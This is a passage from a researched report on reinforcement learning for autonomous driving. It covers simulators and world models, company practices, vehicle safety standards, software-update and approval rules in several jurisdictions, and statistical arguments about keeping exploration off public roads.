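The simplest protection is to keep the policy where the simulator is reliable. RAD ends an episode when the car strays too far, and NVIDIA ignores test events more than 4 metres from the recorded path. The robotics project *WoVR* (2026) addresses errors that build up as generated video gets longer. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), WoVR keeps each run short by starting from selected key moments, and it continues to update the world model along with the policy. The survey also recommends letting a policy learn only from situations that the world model's data supports. Such limits give the policy less practice in unusual situations, which were a large part of the reason for using RL.

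Developers can also look for the simulator's worst errors and correct them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats this as a contest in which one player searches for the policy whose simulated score differs most from its real one, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink the difference. For cars, the real score of a dangerous policy is hard to obtain. *ReSim* (2025) notes that collecting varied examples of hazardous driving in the real world is infeasible. It fills the gap with data from other sources, including simulation, which helps only to the extent that those sources represent hazards accurately.

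A third option is to drive the same situation in simulation and in reality, then compare the results. Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving software, reports a "realism score" of 99.7% from such paired tests, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waymo says its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date but doesn't share a similar measurement. Waabi's figure is more useful because it comes from a comparison with real driving, but Waabi designed the test itself. A simulator could also score well on average by matching reality almost perfectly in ordinary driving, yet still be wrong about the last second before a crash.

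### What companies say they do

Published accounts differ greatly in how much they reveal:

| Company | What RL trains | Where it explores | Where the result has driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driving software | Simulation with reacting traffic | Robotaxis |
| NVIDIA | Alpamayo-R1 | Plans scored against recorded scenes | A test car |
| XPeng | VLA 2.0 | Generated video | Cars with internal road testers |
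| Xiaomi | A camera-based driving model | Generated video | Simulation |
| Horizon Robotics | The research system RAD | Rebuilt streets | Simulation |
| PlusAI | A planner for trucks | Self-play | Intended for its trucks |
| comma.ai | Nothing, since it uses imitation | Does not apply | Users' cars |

Waymo is the clearest case of RL in a commercial service. Its system has a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic that evaluates the driving. RL uses the Critic's feedback as a training signal, and a separate check in the car validates what the Driver proposes. In February 2026, Waymo added a world model that generates both camera and lidar data, and said its Driver covers billions of miles in virtual worlds (Waymo, 2026). That mileage measures the amount of practice, but not how much safer RL makes the cars.

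The truck developer PlusAI (2026) says self-play lets its SuperDrive software practise difficult negotiations with other drivers "millions of times". A hand-written safety layer then checks the planner's proposed paths for collisions and other violations. Mobileye suggested the same combination of a learned planner and hand-written safety rules in 2016. PlusAI's promise that the truck will respond "calmly, predictably, and safely" is a marketing claim that only failure rates could support.

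comma.ai, which develops openpilot, is easy to misclassify because it trains in a world model. As *Learning to Drive from a World Model* explains, its simulator supplies the correct action along with each image, both derived from human driving. The policy practises in situations that its own steering has created, but it learns by copying the correct action and receives no reward. A world model can therefore be part of a product that uses no RL at all.

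*Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes imitation as still the dominant way to train camera-based driving systems, and RL directly from sensor data as still unstable and wasteful. Most of the companies in the table use RL to improve a network that has already learned from people, and they keep the exploration in simulation. Gao and colleagues call closed-loop training on real roads prohibitively risky and expensive, and XPeng wants to train its policy to recover from near-accidents that would be too dangerous to explore in a real car.

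## Safety standards and permits for driving software that changes

Most vehicle safety rules assume that a company installs the policy its engineers tested and then leaves it unchanged. If engineers retrain the policy every night, they need new safety evidence for each version before the next morning's drive. When the car changes its policy while driving, the evidence always applies to a version it no longer runs.

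### What the engineering standards require

Engineering standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Four matter most for a learned policy, which might, for example, plan a path that passes cyclists too closely.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise from faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a failing memory chip that corrupts some of the numbers in the driving network. Under the standard's change management rules (Part 8, clause 8), engineers analyse how a proposed change could affect safety before they make it, then repeat the tests it affects. They can do this for a driving policy retrained overnight, but a policy that updates itself on the road changes before anyone can analyse the update.

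The network may also pass cyclists too closely because its training data contained few of them. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which occur even when every part works as designed. Developers test the dangerous situations they know about and search for others. Clause 13 extends this work to monitoring after release. A retrained policy can fail where the old one succeeded, as Ren and colleagues found with cars that cut in. Engineers who retest only the situations that caused the latest interventions would miss such failures.

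ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, from the choice of training data to measures during operation (clause 14). Engineers have to revisit much of this work when they retrain a model because the data have changed. The process suits a model that engineers train and evaluate before release but is hard to apply to one that gathers its own training data in traffic.

The American standard UL 4600 covers the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not require a set number of test miles or a particular technology. Section 8.5, on machine learning, also covers behaviour that changes after deployment. UL 4600 therefore leaves the most room for on-road learning, but the developer would have to argue that every policy the learning procedure might produce is acceptably safe. For Wayve's 2018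 car, that argument could have relied on the private road, the driver and the 10 km/h limit. A car in city traffic would perhaps have a driver, but not the private road or the 10 km/h limit.

Developers could put a safety wrapper around the policy and keep the wrapper frozen. If it blocks every dangerous command, the policy can change without weakening the safety case. But whether a command is dangerous depends on the situation, since hard braking may save a pedestrian or cause a rear-end crash. A wrapper that uses the policy's sensors is also affected by the same sensor errors, as FollowerStopper was on Interstate 24.

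### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

In Europe, Japan and many other markets, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, which is called *type approval*. *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since 22 January 2021, governs software changes to approved vehicles. It comes from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules.

The manufacturer first needs a certified system for managing updates. For each update, it then has to:

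1. Identify the vehicles and software versions concerned.
2. Assess whether the update affects anything the authority approved.
3. If it does, obtain an extension of the approval or a new one before release.
4. Verify and validate the update, and record the result.
5. Install it safely.

An identification number links each approved system to its software. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions that number covers. The rule also applies to updates installed by cable in a workshop, so a company can't avoid it by updating its cars by cable at a depot. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to its previous state, according to the testing company UL Solutions.

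A company can follow these steps for a policy retrained on its servers, if it has the time. A policy that changes in the car skips the second, third and fourth steps. The UN working party on automated vehicles has considered this case. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the working party held that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. The carmakers' international association agreed. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, preferred supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and called this a conservative position.

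A later document on AI in vehicle safety systems, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes regulated systems as not learning in the field at all. It treats each retraining as a new version that engineers must verify, validate and assess again.

An authority could in principle approve a learning procedure, along with fixed limits on what it may change. Manufacturers could cite automatic gearboxes, which can adjust their shifts as their clutches wear without anyone seeking a new approval each time. The comparison works for a learned correction to steering delay, but not for a planner that decides whether to overtake a cyclist. A gearbox adjusts a few numbers whose effects engineers understand, while a policy network has thousands or millions whose combined effect they can discover only by testing.

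Regulators have not settled how large a change must be before it needs approval. Draft UN guidance from 2023, available on GlobalAutoRegs, would require renewed certification before an AI update could "significantly" modify certified functions. Retraining can alter thousands of decisions slightly or one decision badly, and "significantly" is too vague a standard for comparing the two.

### The UN rules on automated driving

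On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, but the two sets differ in legal status.

The first is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). It does not bind manufacturers directly. Countries that signed the underlying agreement start their own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and may decide against it if they give notice of the reason (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

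The other, numbered 185 in draft, is for countries that use type approval. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of it on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. As of December 2026 it is not yet law, and it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Both texts rely less on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. They rest mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer also has to combine virtual, track and road tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). This approach suits software that changes often, since a company can revise a safety case more easily than an authority can rewrite a test. But a safety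 case for one frozen policy doesn't automatically cover the next one. In May 2026 the UN group still listed "system updates and thresholds" as later work (GlobalAutoRegs).

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last revised in March 2026, already gives the European Union its own approval process for driverless cars. Vehicles approved this way must follow the update procedure described above. But EU law lets a manufacturer run a specific test programme on the road with prototypes that lack type approval, so national authorities decide the conditions. A company could therefore try on-road learning under a test permit in one member state and still be unable to sell the car anywhere in the EU.

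Britain separates the stages even more clearly. The first edition of its code of practice for automated vehicle trials, from 2015, asked companies to record the software version in each vehicle and to test every revision in simulation and then on a track before using it on a public road. A policy that updates while the car is driving can't meet that request. The code is guidance, so ignoring it is not itself an offence, but a court could take this into account after a crash. A trial is lawful if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator, in the car or outside it, is ready to take control.

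The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation scheme for self-driving cars in public use. An authorised vehicle must drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, and a named company is responsible for how it drives. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The detailed duties on software changes depend on regulations made under the Act.

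China has the most explicit prohibition. In 2021 its industry ministry barred carmakers from adding or changing automated driving functions through software updates without approval. It tightened the filing requirements for over-the-air updates in 2025, and a mandatory standard for vehicle software updates took effect in 2026. Another standard, GB 44721:2026, sets requirements for the automated driving system itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Road trials run under local permits with their own conditions.

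### California's three stages

California has the most detailed public rules for testing, and it rewrote them on 28 April 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the new sequence, in which a manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to offer vehicles or rides to the public. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one.

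The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to name the software version of each test vehicle when it applies for a permit. Before using public roads, the company must also have tested the vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable. Neither clause specifies what happens when the version changes. Changes to the permit, such as new drivers, new vehicles or a new training programme, need a revised application and a $70 fee. The article's list of these changes does not mention software, but it is expressly incomplete.

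The definition of testing leaves another gap, because it covers driving to assess, demonstrate and validate a system's capabilities but doesn't mention training. A company could reasonably argue that a car learning from takeovers is also being assessed. That argument is weaker for exploration noise, which is added to produce experience rather than to measure performance.

Since April, every application has needed a safety case that covers functional safety, safety of the intended function and "artificial intelligence safety". These match the subjects of ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The requirement applies even with a safety driver on board, and the department is most likely to question a learning policy when it reviews the safety case. The rule also requires the company to describe how it tests and how it handles failed tests, so a learning procedure with no test between updates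 would leave an obvious gap in that description.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that a company already serving the public must get approved in advance, and retraining is not one of them. The seven are a different level of automation, another type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new area, the removal of a restriction such as a ban on driving in snow, another vehicle model, and different days or hours of operation.

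A robotaxi company that wants to add driving in snow needs an amended permit, an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles, which thirty cars each driving 150 miles a day would cover in about five and a half days. If it instead replaced its whole planner and changed nothing else, none of the seven items would require an amendment, although the new planner might pose a greater risk.

The company must still certify that its tests satisfy it that the vehicles are safe, and the department can suspend its permit if it fails to report changes to the information in its application within ten business days. Privately owned cars may not drive themselves until they have installed the available updates that the manufacturer has "fully validated and released". That clause implies that validation comes first, but it requires updates to be installed and doesn't expressly prohibit a car from changing its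 own policy.

The mileage rules similarly count a manufacturer's total miles without requiring one software version to have driven them all. If a company updates its policy nightly and its fleet covers 1,000 miles a day, the 50,000 miles come from 50 different policies. Those miles show that the development process has worked so far, but the policy that goes into service may have driven almost none of them.

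### The end of disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies testing in California had to file annual reports of disengagements, which became the best-known public measure of self-driving progress. Under the old definition, a disengagement occurred when the system detected a failure or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies could differ on when safety required a takeover, so their counts were hard to compare.

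The new rules replace these reports with data on four things:

| Report | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | A drop of at least 3 m/s in speed, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Testing |
| System failures | Malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably | Testing and public use |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane until a person moves them | Testing and public use |
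| Distance | Miles driven | Testing and public use |

Companies also have to report collisions at every stage. The new data are more objective than the old reports and cover robotaxis in service, which those reports left out. Immobilisations had become a practical problem. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

The public record now contains less about policies that learn from takeovers, though. Suppose the car drifts towards a cyclist and the safety driver steers away. This was a disengagement under the old rules, but it now counts only if the drift was a system failure, and a network that runs as designed but outputs a bad action may not have malfunctioned. If the driver brakes hard instead, the car has probably already left autonomous mode, so the braking report may not cover it either. The company can still train on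 its own record of the event, but outsiders can no longer track how often such events happen.

In June 2026, thirty-six companies held permits to test with a driver, and six had received permits to test without one. Test cars drove more than nine million miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them with no driver.

The department also gained milder penalties. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. It can now shrink a fleet, restrict its area or hours, or require a person in the car. If a nightly update went wrong, the department could require safety drivers again without shutting down the service.

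### Federal policy in the United States

Under federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, with no type approval required. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards if it finds a defect. The existing standards cover equipment such as brakes and windscreen wipers. They don't set a level of driving skill for software, so they don't require a new test when a driving policy changes.

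NHTSA is more involved when a vehicle needs an exemption from standards written for human drivers, as one without a steering wheel may. According to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency used to attach one fixed set of conditions for the vehicle's whole life, but concluded that this was often impractical for systems that keep developing. It now issues an initial authorisation and can revise it later. The agency could use this process to set conditions on retraining, but they wouldn't apply to an ordinary car with added sensors, because it doesn't need an exemption.

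Companies also have to report certain crashes. NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. From June 2025 to July 2026, contacting companies about reported crashes, including those involving driver assistance, helped the agency open seven investigations and prompted seven recalls.

A recall by the developer Pony.ai shows why it matters which software version a car runs. In 2021, one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign less than 2.5 seconds after the driving system shut down. According to the California State Assembly, the cause was a rounding discrepancy that a diagnostic function misread. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles, all running software with the same identifiable error, and NHTSA accepted the remedy. If each car had been learning separately, investigators would have had to check which of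 the three policies had the fault.

More federal rules may follow. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026. Any standard must be objective and let manufacturers check their own compliance, but the agency has not decided whether manufacturers would have to check again after each retraining. It is also revising its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). In Congress, a national framework existed only as proposed bills in mid-2026, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

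### One overnight update, rule by rule

Suppose a company runs 30 test cars in San Francisco and its safety drivers take over 12 times in a day, four of them because a car passed a cyclist too closely. Overnight, engineers add the 12 records to the training data and retrain the planner, and they want to drive again at seven in the morning.

To follow the engineering standards, developers record the new version, analyse what the change might affect, and run the old and new planners through the same simulated situations. They then update the safety case and brief the drivers. If the process is automated, one night may be enough, but a night of simulation can't rule out that rare crashes have become more likely.

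California's testing rules don't expressly require approval for the new planner when safety drivers are on board, so the cars can drive at seven. The version on file is now out of date, though, and a careful company would ask the department whether it wants notice.

If the same 30 cars had no drivers, the company would need a driverless permit, and its safety case could no longer rely on a person to catch mistakes. The company would have to apply again only for the listed changes to the operating conditions. If the cars were already carrying paying passengers, it would also have to stand by its certification that they are safe. The law permits nightly releases in both cases, but validating each one is expensive.

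Suppose the company has sold 10,000 type-approved cars with this planner in Germany. As the manufacturer, it has to assess the update under Regulation 156. The update changes how the car passes cyclists, so it very probably affects the approved driving system, and the authority has to agree before release. This could take weeks, so it would make sense for the company to combine many nights of retraining into one update. The update would also need approval in China.

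If the planner instead changed itself after each takeover, with no night in between, the answers would be different:

| Rule | Retrained overnight | Changes while driving |
|---|---|---|
| California, safety driver | Silent on approval | Silent, but hard to reconcile with a named version |
| California, no driver | Costly | No express ban, but very hard to justify in a safety case |
| California, public service | Costly | No express ban, but very hard to certify |
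| US federal law | Silent | Silent |
| Regulation 156, approved cars | Costly, with approval first if it affects approved functions | Forbidden in practice |
| British trials | Costly if the company follows the 2015 advice | Contrary to that advice, but not illegal in itself |
| China, cars on sale | Forbidden without approval | Forbidden without approval |

A trial like Wayve's could therefore still take place on a California street with a trained driver, though SAE International's guidance on real-time changes is stricter than the state's rules.

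Such a trial would also need better records than the law requires. For vehicles in public use, California requires a recorder that saves sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. Investigators could see what the car sensed, but to rerun its decision they would also need the version of the policy that made it. Saving every version would take little storage. A network with ten million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, so one update a minute over an eight-hour day would fill about 19 gigabytes.

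## How strong the reasons are for keeping exploration off public roads

Developers mostly cite danger and cost as their reasons for keeping exploration in simulation. Horizon Robotics' RAD team cited both, XPeng cited danger, and the openpilot project cited cost. University researchers say similar things. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls the difficulty of guaranteeing safety during learning "absolutely unacceptable" in a car. It attributes this difficulty to exploration and the opacity of learned policies, though a frozen network is just as opaque. *Learning robust driving policies without online exploration* (Graves, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) says that the need for intensive exploration impedes deep RL on real robots.

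Wayve added that the training signal weakens as the car improves. Validation, liability and public trust are plausible further reasons, but they are inferred, since none of these developers cites them as reasons for avoiding exploration on the road.

### Risk to people who did not agree to it

The argument from harm has three premises: exploration makes a car more dangerous, some of the danger falls on people who never agreed to it, and the car could learn the same things with less risk to them.

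The danger depends on how well the car already drives. In its raw-pixel test, Wayve's car went 143 metres per takeover. At that rate, a car driving at 30 km/h would need about 1,700 takeovers in an eight-hour day. If the safety driver mishandled one in 1,000, and somebody was in the way in one of every 100 such failures, the car would endanger a person about every two months. A fleet of 100 would do so more than once a day.

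If the cars needed a takeover only every 10,000 km, under the same assumptions the whole fleet would endanger fewer than one person per century. But if the drivers grew so complacent that they missed half of the takeovers, it would endanger one person every 12 weeks. The risk of harm is therefore an overwhelming reason to keep policies that have just started learning off public roads. For small adjustments to a competent policy, the strength of this reason depends on how alert the drivers stay.

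Pedestrians don't consent to sharing the road with learner drivers or with cars testing a frozen policy, so their lack of consent to exploration isn't by itself a sufficient reason to keep it off public roads. But a human learner eventually has to practise on the road, while a program can make most of its early mistakes in a simulator.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, ask how to trade smaller short-term risks against larger long-term gains. Someone could defend exploration on these grounds if it made cars safer sooner than a fleet that drives a frozen policy and sends its records back for retraining. That fleet gathers much of the same experience without deliberate errors, and no trial has measured how much faster an exploring fleet would improve.

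A safety filter can reduce the danger. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, let a policy learn on an uncrewed ground vehicle while a filter checked each proposed action before the vehicle carried it out. Let h be the vehicle's distance from an obstacle beyond the required minimum. The filter predicts the vehicle's motion and accepts an action only if

next h ≥ ρ × present h

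With ρ = 0.9, a margin of 4 metres can shrink to no less than 3.6 metres in one step. If the action fails the test, the filter searches for a safe alternative.

The guarantee depends on accurate prediction. If each step can turn out worse than predicted by up to e, the guaranteed margin falls in the long run to −e/(1 − ρ). An error of 5 centimetres per step gives −0.5 metres, so the vehicle could end up half a metre inside the required clearance. The proof also assumes that the filter always finds a safe alternative. Both conditions are easier to meet among the experiment's prepared obstacles than when a child runs into the road.

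### Too few takeovers to learn from

At 30 km/h, a realistic speed for a town, takeovers become scarce as follows:

| | Takeover every 143 m | Takeover every 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| One car | Every 17 seconds | Every 333 hours |
| 100 cars driving at once | About 6 per second | Every 3.3 hours |
| 100 cars in an eight-hour day | 168,000 takeovers | 2.4 takeovers |

The better policy leads to 70,000 times fewer takeovers per kilometre than the beginner policy. A fleet of 100 cars collects takeovers only 100 times as fast as one car, so a company would need 70,000 cars running the better policy to match one car running the beginner policy.

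Engineers would also struggle to tell whether the policy was improving. If they count n takeovers for each of two policies, the typical error in comparing the rates is about √(2/n). To detect a 10% improvement reliably, they need an error of about 5%, which requires 800 takeovers per policy. At 2.4 takeovers a day, that is 333 days of driving for each. If the program updated the policy every night, it would make hundreds of updates before engineers could tell whether any one of them had helped.

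The weak point in this argument is the premise that the policy learns only from takeovers. Engineers can also reward comfortable gaps or smooth braking, which the car can measure all the time. Li, Wang and colleagues' filter supplies another signal. They train a network to predict

P = (1 − γ)(i₀ + γi₁ + γ²i₂ + …)

where i is 1 at each step when the filter corrects the policy and 0 otherwise. If the car enters a gap too fast and the filter has to correct it two seconds later, P rises for the earlier decision as well. The policy can then learn to slow down in advance. This makes better use of each correction, but what the policy learns is to satisfy the filter, including any faults in the filter's rules.

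Takeovers are scarce, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. The scarcity also affects fleets with frozen driving policies, since their logs contain equally few takeovers. In a simulator, engineers can produce difficult situations on demand, but more signals of ordinary mistakes do not remove the problem Mobileye described with rare crashes.

### Why each update weakens the evidence

Even if a policy learns well, the company has to show that it is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to match human drivers. If F is the probability of a death per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be so large that cars with a death rate of F would have only a 5% chance of getting that far:

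(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109. The top of the fraction is −2.996 and the bottom is almost exactly −F, which gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

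In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure silly because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. But the company would have to put 100,000 cars on the road before knowing how safe they were, and leave the policy unchanged throughout. Lorenzo Strigini, to whom Jones was replying, points out that the calculation assumes neither the car nor its use changes.

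*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. The 8.8 billion figure does rely on a Gaussian approximation, but the calculation assumes about 96 deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

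Less serious crashes are much easier to measure. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the formula gives 1.6 million crash-free miles, which the 100 cars could drive in less than a month. A company could gather useful evidence about ordinary crashes if it updated its policy every few months, but not if it updated it every night.

An update need not make the old evidence worthless. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much of it survives. In their example, a company is 90% confident before road testing that version A is 100 times safer than human drivers. With that head start, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show with 95% confidence that A is at least as safe as a human. The company then replaces it with version B. The last column applies their results to the same 100 cars:

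| Confidence that B is no worse than A | New miles without a death | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | 10 months |
| 80% | About 170 million | 8 years |

At 80%, version B needs more testing than A did, because the company had prior confidence in A but believes only that B is probably no worse.

Even 99% confidence in each update is too little for a policy that updates nightly. If the updates are independent, the chance that none of 100 in a row makes the policy worse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The problem is greater for a policy that changes after every takeover, because each version has driven almost no miles.

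This is the strongest objection to rapid on-road learning, but it applies to any method of changing the policy, including nightly retraining by imitation. A frozen policy, however, could add exploration noise for months, and the evidence would remain valid for that policy with that noise.

Small, bounded changes may need less new evidence. Suppose a car learns only a correction for steering delay, which engineers have limited to between 0 and 0.2 seconds. They can test the car at both ends of the range and at several points between. No comparable test exists for a planner with millions of adjustable numbers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a separate safety system without machine learning could keep the overall failure rate roughly constant as the learned part changes. They call this a first approximation, because changes to the learned part also affect which failures the safety system has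 to catch.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, show how large the discount on earlier evidence can be even when the software hasn't changed. In their example, a car has driven through 1,000 scenarios in winter without a failure, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The winter evidence replaces only about 120 summer scenarios, and further winter driving adds less and less. They leave software updates to future work, so their example doesn't show how much to discount evidence gathered before a policy was retrained.

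### What a real kilometre costs

Simulated cars in Apple's Gigaflow drove 1.6 billion km in less than ten days on eight graphics processors. To compare the cost with that of real driving, suppose each processor costs $3 an hour, a safety driver earns $30 an hour, and real cars average 40 km/h around the clock.

| | Gigaflow | 100 real cars |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 1.6 billion km | Less than 10 days | 46 years |
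| Processors or drivers | Less than $6,000 | $1.2 billion |

The real driving costs more than 200,000 times as much as the simulated driving, not counting the cars. But the comparison understates the cost of simulation because it leaves out the engineers who built the simulator. Gigaflow also represents cars as rectangles with no cameras, and generating realistic video for every decision takes far more computing.

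A real car can also learn something useful in far less than 1.6 billion km. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained a vehicle with 100,000 decisions at ten a second, which takes less than three hours of driving and about $83 in wages at the assumed rate. Remonda and colleagues' simulation-trained race car needed less than an hour on the track. For a narrow task, real driving can be cheaper than making a simulator accurate enough.

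The wage cost per takeover rises steeply as the policy improves, from 14 cents when takeovers happen every 17 seconds to $10,000 when they happen every 333 hours. Cost is therefore a good reason to teach general driving skill in simulation, but not a good reason to rule out a few hours of real driving for a final adjustment.

### Liability and public trust

A company may also fear that a crash during exploration would be harder to defend than one caused by a frozen policy. If random steering noise contributed to the crash, the company would have to explain why it designed its software to sometimes take an action rated lower than another available one. It might also have to identify which of thousands of short-lived policies was driving.

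A single crash can halt a company's testing for months. After the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber did not resume testing for about nine months. The public might be angrier about a crash if the company had knowingly let the car make mistakes, but there is little evidence for this.

Liability gives a company a reason to be cautious even where the law does not forbid on-road learning. It adds little to the ethical argument from harm, because the company would be liable mainly for that harm.

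### What simulators and logs leave out

Simulators get real behaviour wrong, from sliding tyres to hesitant drivers, and policies can exploit these errors. This is the best argument for learning on the road. It is a good reason to collect real data, but a frozen policy or a human driver can collect most of it. Graves and colleagues trained driving policies entirely on recorded real-world data, and report that the policies coped with damaged lane markings and road shapes that were missing from the recordings.

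If a cautious policy always waits for a large gap at a busy junction, engineers can't learn from its logs how many drivers would have let it in if it had edged forward by half a metre, and any figure they get from a simulator is only a guess.

Engineers can test whether a car should edge forward slightly more by releasing a frozen version that does so, first on a track and then in a few cars with safety drivers. This is also an experiment on other road users, so periodic releases are a slow form of exploration. But people choose each change and test it before the public encounters it. With monthly releases, a company can try only 12 such changes a year in each group of cars, which leaves time to measure the common kinds of mistake.

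*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* describes periodic offline retraining as the usual practice and criticises it because more data can make a policy worse in some situations. Its alternative is a program that calls for help before it makes a mistake. A world model estimates the probability c of a safety violation and its own uncertainty u, and combines them:

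danger = βc + (1 − β)u

With β = 0.5, c = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the result is 0.4. If the limit is 0.5 on a familiar road, the policy keeps driving. Where the world model has recently predicted badly, the limit might drop to 0.3, and an expert takes over while the policy learns from the expert's actions. The method avoids some dangerous exploration, provided that the world model's uncertainty estimate is high when its predictions are unreliable.

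Low speeds and private sites also reduce the harm exploration can cause, but a car on an empty road can't learn whether another driver will let it merge.

### The search for a counterexample

A search of published work up to December 2026 found no full-sized car whose policy RL updated while it drove on a public road.

Li and colleagues' 2025 experiment at Tianjin University comes closest to exploration on public roads. Their policy started with random parameters and learned on campus roads used by real pedestrians, cyclists and cars. A driver could take over with the steering wheel, the pedals or a switch. The vehicle behaved almost randomly for the first 10,000 steps. Takeovers became less frequent, then rose sharply at about 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more complicated situations with other road users. After training, the vehicle also drove a second route with a busy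 junction.

People passing by had probably not agreed to take part in the campus training, so the argument from harm applies even though a campus is not an ordinary public road. The researchers don't give the size of their unmanned ground vehicle, and they report takeover rates for the training but no collision figures. In simulation, the same method averaged 32 collisions in 50,000 steps, or one every two and a half minutes.

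The Tsinghua University work shown at the 2022 Winter Olympics is a less clear case. In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) say that their policy improves with data collected during driving and never performs worse than the car's default policy. They tested it on an experimental vehicle, but they do not say in their summary that the policy was updated in public traffic.

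An RL policy that sets speed limits on road signs has affected far more members of the public. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report using it on 67 overhead signs along Interstate 24. They trained it in a traffic simulator, then ran it on live sensor data without letting it control the signs. It went into service in March 2024 and had made about ten million decisions by the end of April. Hand-written rules checked each limit and left the policy's choice unchanged up to 98% of the time.

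| Case | Where the policy learned | Why it is not a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2007 | Test course | No public road |
| Wayve, 2018 | Private road | No public road |
| Cao and colleagues, 2023 | Data from driving | Unclear whether it updated in public traffic |
| Interstate 24 speed limits, 2024 | Simulator | Not a car, and no learning on the road |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Campus roads | Not an ordinary public road, vehicle size not given |
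| Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Prepared obstacle layouts | No public road |
| *Self-Aware Active Learning*, 2026 | Field tests | A mobile robot |
| Remonda and colleagues, 2026 | Oval race course | No public road |
| Selim and colleagues, 2026 | Recorded data | The truck's policy did not learn on the track |

A company could have run such a trial without publishing it. Companies reveal little about how they train their policies, and California's reports would not necessarily show that a test car was learning as it drove.
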